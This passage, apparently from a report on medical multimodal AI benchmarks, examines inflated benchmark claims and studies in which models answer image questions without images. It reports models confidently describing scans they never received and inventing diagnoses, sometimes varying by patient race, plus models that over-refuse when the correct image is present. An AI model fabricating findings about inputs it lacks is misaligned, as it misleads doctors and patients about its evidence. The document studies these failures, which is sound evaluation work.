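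According to the summary of the Med-Gemini paper, the models improved on GPT-4V "by an average relative margin of 44.5%" over the seven benchmarks. A relative margin is the gain in percentage points divided by the older score, so this figure does not mean that scores rose by an average of 44.5 points. On the NEJM Image Challenge, for example, Med-Gemini scored 69.7% and GPT-4V scored 61.0%, which is an absolute gain of 8.7 points and a relative gain of 14.3% (8.7 / 61.0).

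The appendix to the paper gives the GPT-4V scores for all seven benchmarks, so the average can be recalculated:

| Benchmark | GPT-4V | Med-Gemini | Absolute gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | 61.0 | 69.7 | 8.7 | 14.3% |
| USMLE-MM | 80.4 | 93.5 | 13.1 | 16.3% |
| MMMU health and medicine | 64.7 | 67.3 | 2.6 | 4.0% |
| ECG-QA | 51.6 | 57.7 | 6.1 | 11.8% |
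| Path-VQA | 36.0 | 64.7 | 28.7 | 79.7% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 35.9 | 71.8% |
| Slake-VQA | 41.0 | 87.5 | 46.5 | 113.4% |
| **Average** | | | **20.2** | **44.5%** |

The average is calculated correctly, but the gains differ sharply between two groups of benchmarks. The relative gain averages 11.5% on the three benchmarks where Med-Gemini had no training on medical images, and 69.2% on the four where it had trained on the same dataset. Slake-VQA, PAD-UFES-20 and Path-VQA account for 85% of the total gain across all seven.

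GPT-4V had no comparable training on those three datasets. Google gave it the same prompts as Med-Gemini, including instructions on the answer format, but training on thousands of Slake questions also teaches a model how Slake's answers are usually worded. Because token F1 rewards matching words, some of the gap may reflect style. Med-PaLM M is a fairer comparison because it was also a medical model that Google had fine-tuned. Med-Gemini scored 2.0 points higher than Med-PaLM M on Path-VQA and about 2 points lower on each of the other two datasets.

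In the ECG-QA row, the score labeled "GPT-4V" is for GPT-4 with SE-WRN. In that setup, GPT-4 worked from another network's output and did not receive the ECG trace as an image.

The same gain in percentage points is a larger relative gain when the older score is low. A rise from 40% to 50% is a relative gain of 25%, while a rise from 80% to 90% is a relative gain of 12.5%, even though it halves the number of errors. On USMLE-MM, Med-Gemini made three errors and GPT-4V made nine. That difference of six questions is a 16% relative gain in accuracy, or a 67% reduction in errors.

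### How people score on the NEJM Image Challenge

Visitors to the journal's website can answer the weekly question, and the site shows how many chose each option. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used these votes to compare visitors with AI models. Visitors were right 49% of the time on average over 945 questions, while GPT-4V Turbo, a later version of GPT-4V, scored 63%.

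The 49% figure comes from the votes of whoever chose to answer, so it doesn't measure doctors' accuracy. The votes don't show whether a respondent was a dermatologist or a student, or whether they looked something up. The journal also picks unusual and instructive cases. In one question, 79% of respondents recognised pectus excavatum, a sunken breastbone, in a picture that GPT-4V got wrong. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024) reports that the share of correct votes ranged from 28% to 88% across 207 recent questions. A specialist answering only questions in their own field, with time to think, might do far better than the average respondent.

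The choice of questions has a large effect on the models' scores and hardly any on people's. Buckley and colleagues' results show this clearly:

| Questions | Number | GPT-4V Turbo | Website visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2005 to 2023 | 945 | 63% | 49% |
| 2018 to April 2023 | 273 | 79% | 51% |
| After April 2023 | 35 | 89% | 49% |

GPT-4V Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, so memorised answers can't explain its high score on the newest questions. Buckley and colleagues point instead to the longer patient descriptions in recent questions, which helped the models but not the human respondents.

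Pal and Sankarasubbu (2024), in *Gemini Goes to Med School*, used a set of 100 questions from the same quiz and reported 88% for GPT-4V and 61.45% for Gemini Pro. Buckley and colleagues measured only 41% for Gemini Pro 1.0 on the full collection. Anyone who set GPT-4V's 88% beside Med-Gemini's 69.7% would conclude that GPT-4V was much the better model, when on nearly the same questions it was almost 9 points worse. (The figure of 61.45% is itself odd, because 100 questions scored right or wrong can only give a whole number. It would fit 51 correct answers out of 83, so perhaps some questions dropped out.)

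### Scores in 2026

Med-Gemini scored 67.3% on the medical questions in the MMMU validation set, and general models have since overtaken it. Wizwand's *Medical Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding on MMMU Med (val)*, a page that collects published results, lists 83.3% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 79.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in February 2026. The medical model MedXIAOHE leads with 87.5%.

For harder questions with images, developers now often use MedXpertQA-MM, the image part of MedXpertQA. Its 2,000 questions have five options each and are on average about ten times as long as Slake's. Some come from the NEJM Image Challenge, others from licensing, specialty and radiology exams. A typical question includes one or more images and details of the patient's history or test results.

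Zuo and colleagues started with 10,868 image questions and kept fewer than a fifth. To remove those that people found easy, they used records of how thousands of people had answered and calculated a Brier score for each question:

B = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

N is the number of options, yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢ is the share of respondents who chose option i. A higher B means a harder question. Suppose a question has five options and half the respondents choose the right one. If the other half spread evenly over the wrong options, B is about 0.06. If they all choose the same wrong option, B is 0.10. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but in the second, a single wrong option misleads half the respondents.

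The team also had eight AI models attempt the questions, and dropped any question that one of the weaker models answered correctly on all four attempts. Language models then reworded the remaining questions to make memorised answers less useful, and licensed doctors checked the results. A score on MedXpertQA-MM can't be compared directly with one on the NEJM Image Challenge, because the MedXpertQA-MM questions were selected to be difficult for people and for the AI models of 2024.

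Leading models now do well on them. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, publishes scores for the public questions alongside scores for its own extended version, whose questions it keeps private:

| Model | Public MedXpertQA-MM | Mercor's private version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 62.1% |
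| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 60.8% |

These scores were measured under favourable conditions. According to its *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor runs every model at maximum reasoning effort and averages the public score over three runs on 200 of the questions. Meta also uses the highest reasoning setting, but on all 2,000 questions. For competitors' models, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* calls for the better of the competitor's own result and Meta's. A clinic using the same models at a cheaper, faster setting could get lower accuracy.

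Small models that a hospital could run itself score far lower than large ones. Wizwand's *Knowledge and reasoning on MedXpertQA text + MM* lists 74.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 26.4% for the small MedGemma 1.5 on MedXpertQA's text and image questions combined. Random guessing would score about 14.5%, because the text questions have ten options and the image questions have five.

All five models in Mercor's table lose between 12 and 21 points on the private questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash loses the most and falls from first place to third, although with only 200 questions the differences among the private scores are well within the margin of error. The models may have been trained on the public questions, which have been online in MedXpertQA since January 2025. Mercor's questions may also be harder, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are no longer enough. Testing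 a model trained before 2025 on both sets would help separate the two explanations. If it lost as many points, the private questions would have to be harder.

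## Answering image questions without seeing the image

A correct answer on a benchmark earns the same credit whether the model found it in the image or in the accompanying text. Researchers can separate the two by asking the same questions again without the images. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with six medical benchmarks, including the NEJM Image Challenge, MedXpertQA-MM and the medical part of MMMU. Across 13 set-ups of open models, accuracy averaged 62.6% with the full question and 54.0% without the image. It fell further, to 43.8%, when the models received the image and the answer options but no other text.

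### How the text reveals the answer

The vignette alone is often enough to answer the question, as in the invented example of the tall, thin young smoker. When the vignette is short, a model can use base rates, meaning how common each disease is in patients of that age and sex.

The answer options also contain clues. The models in Wang and colleagues' study scored 29.7% when given only the options, compared with about 20% for random guessing on a five-option question. To find out which features helped, the researchers rewrote options without changing the medical content or the correct answer. In 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the others, and removing that difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Removing conspicuous words such as "always" and "never" from incorrect options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and evening out details of place or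 direction lowered it by 4.8 points. After the length edits, models chose the rewritten incorrect options 9.5 points more often, so they had probably been using length as a clue, although the new wording may also have made those options more plausible. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) also reports above-chance accuracy from the options alone.

Question writers also leave patterns across a whole dataset. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) warns that a model can learn which phrasings are almost always followed by "yes" in chest X-ray data. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) report that a text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on 452 yes-or-no questions without receiving any X-rays. The finding named in the question was present in every case, so always answering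 "yes" would have scored 100%. On a larger set that included healthy cases, the same model's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was 49.4%, no better than chance.

A high score without images can come from medical knowledge or from quirks of the test, and Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, offer a way to tell which. They train a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions, test it on the remaining fifth, and rotate until it has answered every question. If training raises the score, the questions contain patterns that a model can learn. On MMMU the training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images, so general knowledge probably explains most of that score. On VSI-Bench, a non-medical test of spatial reasoning with template questions,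 training added 17.9 points. (More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2".)

### A text-only model on a chest X-ray test

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On test questions it had not trained on, this "super-guesser" scored higher than all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, and more than 10% higher than the radiologists' average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays convincingly.

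The way ReXVQA was made helps to explain this result. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *ReXVQA* that OpenAI's GPT-4o turned radiologists' reports into bullet points and then into multiple-choice questions, without using the images. A program that generates hundreds of thousands of wrong options is likely to leave patterns in them. For example, reports very often state that there is no pneumothorax, so "pneumothorax" may be a good guess whenever a question asks which finding is absent. Asadi and colleagues did not identify the patterns that their model used, so this is only one possibility.

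The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds. The human readers were three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Neither they nor, presumably, most of the frontier models had practised on 100,000 questions by the same author. The super-guesser can't read X-rays, so a high score on ReXVQA doesn't show that a model can. The same applies to MedGemma's 83.2%, which Pal and colleagues presented as the first time AI had consistently beaten experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

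### Confident descriptions of missing images

Asadi and colleagues found that models answering without an image usually weren't open about how they did so, though a model can be open about this and still answer correctly. They use "mirage" to mean a model's confident description of an image it never received. In an ordinary hallucination, the model adds false details to its account of a real input.

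To measure how often this happens, the team wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with no images attached. The questions are spread evenly over 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The team used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted responses that did neither as mirages. The frontier models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories.

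The made-up findings were specific, such as Gemini 3 Pro's report of an acute stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery on a brain scan that did not exist. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that was not provided, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Researchers often begin a test by instructing the model to rely on the visual evidence. When Asadi and colleagues added such an instruction, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through their developer interfaces, but most of that advantage disappeared when the message included a line stating that it had one attachment. Hospital software could easily add such a line and then fail to attach the scan.

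In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, for 14 models on a test that included blank and unrelated images.

Diagnoses of imagined medical images also leaned towards serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of non-existent image, 200 times each: a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart trace, pathology slide and photograph of a mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. These included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a diagnosis could cause needless alarm or an unnecessary procedure.

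This result comes from one model and one style of prompt, and the opposite error occurs as well. When the researchers behind *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) removed the scans from their CT and MRI questions, the small MedGemma almost always chose "no pathology seen". That default would falsely reassure patients who are ill. (The same benchmark shows that better design can help, since models without the scans scored close to random guessing on it.)

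### The mirage score and chance

Asadi and colleagues also tested four frontier models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM. They summarised the results with a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

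The mirage score gives a model credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 50% on five-option questions with images and 40% without them. Its mirage score is 80%, but random guessing would score 20% in either case. Subtracting chance from both figures gives a better comparison:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance) = (40 − 20) / (50 − 20) ≈ 67%

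The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions like the 430 from VQA-RAD, where chance is 50%. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67% and a corrected score of zero. Part of the difference between medical and general benchmarks could therefore come from the number of answer options per question.

For three of the models, the paper gives enough detail to calculate both scores on the two medical benchmarks with five options:

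| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
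| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than half of their above-chance accuracy without images. Gemini 3 Pro depended on the images much more. (The correction assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know. If Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer some questions without images, its corrected scores are too low.)

The published figures for Gemini 3 Pro also conflict with one of Asadi and colleagues' main claims, that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and images added 39.9 points. The counts without images may come from a different run than the paper's main comparison.

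### What happens when models know they are guessing

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tested when it was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

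The researchers suggest that when the model assumes an image exists, it may draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it deliberately guesses. Their experiment can't establish this, because the guessing prompt also asked the model to explain its answer, and any change in wording can affect accuracy. Either way, a benchmark designer who only asks models to guess will miss some of the questions they can answer without the image.

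When Gemini 3 Pro answered without images, it scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM if the instructions named the benchmark. This suggests the model had learned something about these tests in training.

### Filtering out questions that don't need the image

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for making fairer comparisons:

1. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images.
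2. The researchers remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an optional step, they train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions that it can answer.
4. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

They applied steps 1, 2 and 4 to three benchmarks, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. About three-quarters of the questions disappeared, and most scores fell:

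| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

If the three models guessed at random and independently on five-option questions, the filter would remove 49% of a perfect benchmark, because all three would be wrong on only 51% (0.8³) of the questions. The filter's result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of the questions were faulty.

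The scores after filtering are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing, but this doesn't mean the images confused it. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering. Even these comparisons can depend on a few questions. GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM by about ten questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro by about five.

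Wang and colleagues combined filtering with repairs to produce MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 image questions. Despite its name, the set doesn't come from the text-only MedQA. The models' accuracy without images fell to 5.2% on this set, but with the full question it was only 26.6%. The researchers classified 70 errors and attributed 29 to problems with the question or data. Selecting questions that models can't answer will also select questions that nobody could answer properly.

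Removing the same number of questions at random is a useful way to check whether a filter's effect depends on which questions it removes. Brown and colleagues did this for VSI-Bench, where their filters removed 54% of the questions. Filtering widened the gap between one fine-tuned model's scores with and without vision from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. B-Clean has no such comparison.

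### When inference from the history is good medicine

One objection to all these tests is that doctors use the patient's history too. A radiologist wants to know why someone ordered the scan, and a doctor who suspects a collapsed lung from the history alone is reasoning well. Wang and colleagues accept this point and judge each question separately. A patient's age may be necessary for the diagnosis in one question and an unintended clue in another, and a chest tube may be what the examiner wants the model to find.

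The objection is sound for vignettes and base rates. A correct answer based on the history may be useful to a doctor, although it isn't evidence that the model can read the image. The objection doesn't apply to clues in the answer options, such as the longest option usually being correct, because doctors diagnosing real patients aren't given multiple-choice options.

Nor does it excuse claiming to see a finding. A model could reasonably write that the history suggests a pneumothorax and that it has received no X-ray. If it writes instead that the X-ray shows a collapsed right lung, a doctor will treat this as new evidence. Suppose that the history makes a pneumothorax 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a real reading of the X-ray has 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity (a false-alarm rate of 4%), a positive result multiplies the odds by 20:

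1.5 × (0.80 / 0.04) = 30, or a probability of about 97%

If the model has only made up X-ray findings from the patient's history, the probability is still 60%. A doctor who believes it is 97% has counted the history twice, and may put a chest drain in a patient who doesn't need one.

### Why training produces mirages

During training, a model loses points for giving a low probability to the correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the most a model can gain by using the image is:

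H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The first term is the entropy of the answer A given only the question Q, and the second is its entropy given both the question and the image V. Their difference, the conditional mutual information, is how much the image adds. If the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 95% of the time, the entropy without the image is only 0.29 bits, so the image can add at most that much. It could add up to a full bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Training on predictable questions therefore does little to teach a model to use the image.

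Ordinary training data also contains no questions with missing images, so the model doesn't learn to point out when an image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it responds as if it had the most likely image for the question. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the model so often describes disease when it has no image.

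In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that there are two kinds of mirage. With "textual biases", the model works out the answer from the words alone. With "spurious images", it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. The distinction matters for benchmark design because removing clues from the text would help with the first kind but probably not the second.

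The team looked for signs of mirages inside two open models using probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They labelled a response to a real image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. On VQA-RAD, simple probes identified these responses with 72–75% accuracy, compared with 59–62% for a classifier that used only the words of the response. Probes that compared the activations with and without the image reached 96–97%. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

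The evidence for two separate kinds is indirect. The probes worked better on VQA-RAD than on MedXpertQA, and the questions differ in how much their text reveals. GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the mirage-like cases in VQA-RAD as questions that a person could not answer without the image, compared with 50% in MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. A model may also give the same answer twice because the text and the image both support it, so some responses labelled as mirage-like may be proper readings of the image.

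### Invented diagnoses that depend on the patient

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested whether an invented diagnosis changes with the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra asked three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole. The prompt said there was one attachment, but there was none. Each request either gave no personal details or described one of 12 kinds of patient. Vohra repeated every version 100 times with each model, producing 11,700 responses.

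Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined to give a diagnosis, while GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every kind of patient and image. For 32-year-old Black patients with a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of responses. For a mole on a 65-year-old man, its most common answer was melanoma if he was white and a harmless growth if he was Black.

Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined to answer, with a few exceptions. It diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100 when the user was a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", but declined every time when Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion". A safety test that used only "lesion" would have missed the problem.

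Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, so the models may have learned true differences in prevalence, racial bias from their training data, or both. Vohra's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the models diagnosed a specific disease from a few words about the patient.

In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the written explanation stated that the image was missing, but the separate diagnosis field still named melanoma. Hospital software might copy only that field into a patient's record. The results may not apply to ordinary conversation, because Vohra's set-up required the models to fill in a form, although they could leave the diagnosis empty.

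### Models that use the image or decline to answer

None of these studies shows that models always ignore images. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether models use the image by replacing each chest X-ray with another patient's and leaving the question unchanged. When the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, three of the five multimodal models changed about half of their previously correct answers. They changed only about a quarter when it called for the same answer, so they were using what the X-ray showed to some extent. A fourth model, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" whatever the image showed, and the fifth changed its answers about equally often in both conditions. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. Microsoft researchers also removed and replaced images in a wider set of stress tests, reported in *The Illusion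 of Readiness in Health AI* (2025).

Models may also receive images that are too poor to use. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested this by gradually blurring medical images or adding noise until they reached a breaking point for each dataset. At that point, MedGemma still answered every question about skin lesions, and about 64% of its answers were wrong. With photographs of the retina, it answered in 65% of cases under noise but only 16% under blur.

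Software can check the image before releasing an answer. Miah and colleagues used a separate model to measure how well the image matched the question, and withheld the answer if the match was poor. This reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%.

Ahmed and colleagues trained models on four versions of each question: one with the correct image, one with a blank image, one with a wrong image of the same kind and one with an unrelated image. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Across 15 training runs on ten different models, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the trained models sometimes refused to answer when the image was correct. In four runs with the same model, this happened in 3.5% to 25% of cases.

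The training eliminated mirages for blank images. Most of the remaining mirages involved the wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Hospital staff are least likely to notice this mistake, because the model's answer describes a real X-ray and sounds normal.

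## What happens to scores when the questions are altered

Besides removing the image, researchers have altered test questions by shuffling the answer options, replacing some of them, swapping the image for a different one and rewording the text. A dependable model should revise its answer if a change makes a medical difference and keep it otherwise.

Microsoft researchers ran the broadest set of such tests on medical images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, covers six general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 as "Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications". The detailed results below come from the preprint.

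### Removing the image

Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 743 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge and 1,141 from the medical journal JAMA. Removing the images lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions (99 fewer correct answers) and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions (42 fewer).

The difference between the journals probably reflects the questions more than the model. The team had clinicians rate several benchmarks on ten criteria, such as whether someone could answer without the image and how closely they would have to look at it. The clinicians judged that most JAMA questions needed much reasoning but could be answered from the text alone.

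For a stricter test, the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the images. The text was often just "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 got 116 right with the images (66.3%) and 66 right without them (37.7%). Random guessing among five options would get about 35 right, and almost never 66.

In one of these questions, the options were carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini (a smaller OpenAI model) all chose dermatomyositis, the correct answer, without the picture. They chose it again after the researchers moved it from B to E, so they had not just memorised the letter. Their training data may have included the question, or they may have learned that dermatomyositis is a common answer in picture quizzes.

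Without images, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got only six of the 175 questions right, which is below chance, because it often refused to answer. Every model had been instructed to reply only with one of the options, so GPT-4o could not point out the missing image without breaking that instruction. But a doctor would want software to refuse if it had not received a scan.

### Shuffling the answer options

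The researchers then put the options for the same 175 questions in a random order, which changes nothing medically. These are the numbers of correct answers before and after:

| Model | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 → 56 | 116 → 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 → 58 | 118 → 123 |
| o3 | 66 → 55 | 108 → 112 |
| o4-mini | 59 → 59 | 103 → 97 |
| GPT-4o | 6 → 1 | 81 → 82 |

Gu and colleagues take the losses without images as a sign that models rely on the position of the options. But GPT-5's net loss is ten questions, and the totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, as with Med-Gemini's lead over GPT-4 on MedQA. If GPT-5 lost ten correct answers and gained none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about once in 500 tests. If it lost 20 and gained ten, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in ten.

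With images, GPT-5 gained eight correct answers, and the researchers suggest that random variation may explain such gains. It could also explain much of the ten-question loss. Running each version several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

The results with images matter more for a clinic, and shuffling had little effect on overall accuracy in those tests. But many individual answers can change even when the total is stable. GPT-5 got 116 questions right in one order and 124 in the other, so the number it got right both times could be from 65 to 116. A stricter score would give credit only for questions a model answers correctly in every order.

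### Replacing the wrong options

Next, Gu and colleagues replaced between one and four of the distractors with options taken from other questions. The correct answer stayed in the list. GPT-5's accuracy moved in opposite directions depending on whether it had the image:

| Distractors replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
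| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The rise in accuracy with images is unsurprising, since unrelated options are easier to rule out, for a doctor as well as a model. But it shows how much the choice of wrong options affects a score. On the same pictures, GPT-5's error rate fell from about 34% to 9% when the wrong options were replaced with unrelated ones.

Gu and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy without images as a "brittle dependency on dataset artifacts". The initial 37.7% does suggest such a dependency, because the model had no picture to go on. But the fall to 20% isn't good evidence of one, because even an ideal model could only guess or decline when given no image, almost no text and four unrelated alternatives.

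The fall is still a clue to where the extra correct answers came from. The correct option was present throughout, so recognising it as a common quiz answer does not fully explain them. The original distractors must have helped, either because the model recognised a question from its training by the full set of five options, or because examiners tend to choose distractors that resemble the right answer in some way.

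In another version, the researchers replaced one distractor with the word "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. The researchers conclude that models treat "Unknown" as a weak distractor and not as a chance to admit uncertainty. Simple arithmetic supports them. If GPT-5 had ignored "Unknown", and its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the four distractors, its accuracy would have risen to about 45%:

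37.7 / (100 − 62.3 / 4) ≈ 0.45

The gain is therefore about what one would expect from four options instead of five, and is no evidence of better or worse medical reasoning. OpenAI's o3 did not gain; its correct answers fell from 66 to 60. Hospitals should worry that most models rarely chose "Unknown", the honest answer, when it was available. The accuracy scoring did not reward this choice. It counted "Unknown" as wrong, although the researchers' own worked examples mark it as the right response when the image is missing.

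### Swapping the picture

The most demanding test used 40 NEJM questions whose answers depended on specific visual features. Gu and colleagues kept the text and options but replaced each picture with one that matched one of the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

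According to the researchers, this shows that models rely on learned links between pictures and answers instead of interpreting the pictures. The figures also support a more favourable interpretation. If GPT-5 had ignored the new pictures and repeated its old answers, all its previously correct answers would have been wrong, and it would have scored at most 16.7%. It scored 51.7%, so it must often have changed its answer to fit the new picture. That agrees with what Lotfinia and colleagues found when they swapped chest X-rays.

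The new pictures may also have been harder. The researchers found them with Google Image Search and checked by hand that each matched its label, but they acknowledge that the substitutes could be less clear than the originals, which the journal's editors chose to show a condition well. In one published example, all five models answered "Paget disease" when shown a picture meant to illustrate a cerebral aneurysm. The models may share a weakness, but an ambiguous picture would produce the same result. Testing doctors on the swapped questions would help settle this. If their accuracy also fell by 30 points, the new pictures would explain the drop.

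The sample is also small. Scores such as 83.3% are impossible with 40 answers but possible with 120, perhaps because each question had three substitute pictures or each model answered three times. Either way, the 120 answers cover only 40 questions, so they are less informative than answers to 120 separate cases would be.

### A robustness score that refusals can raise

Gu and colleagues combined the five tests into one robustness score. For each test they calculated a fragility value f between 0 and 1, then subtracted the average from 1:

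R = 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅) / 5

For the 175 questions that need an image, for example, fragility is the accuracy above chance that remains without one:

f₂ = max(0, accuracy without images − 20) / 80

GPT-5 scored 37.7% without images, so its value is 0.22. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it refused, so its value is zero. Applying the published formulas to the published results gives these approximate scores:

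| Fragility in each test | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Image removed, image needed | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Options shuffled | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Distractors replaced | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Picture swapped | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| **Robustness score** | **0.83** | **0.95** |

GPT-4o appears more robust, although GPT-5 was more accurate with every set of images, including the swapped ones. Refusals lower a model's accuracy but can raise its robustness score. A program that refused every question would get a perfect 1.00, and one that guessed at random would average the same score, because changing the images would not lower the expected accuracy of either.

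Some components of the score also conflict. The first penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is removed, so a model that truly read the images would do badly on it. The second penalises a model for keeping its accuracy without the image. The distractor component counts a model as fragile if it does better on an easier question. The separate test results are more informative than the combined score, and readers need the accuracy figures beside them.

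### Newer models and reworded questions

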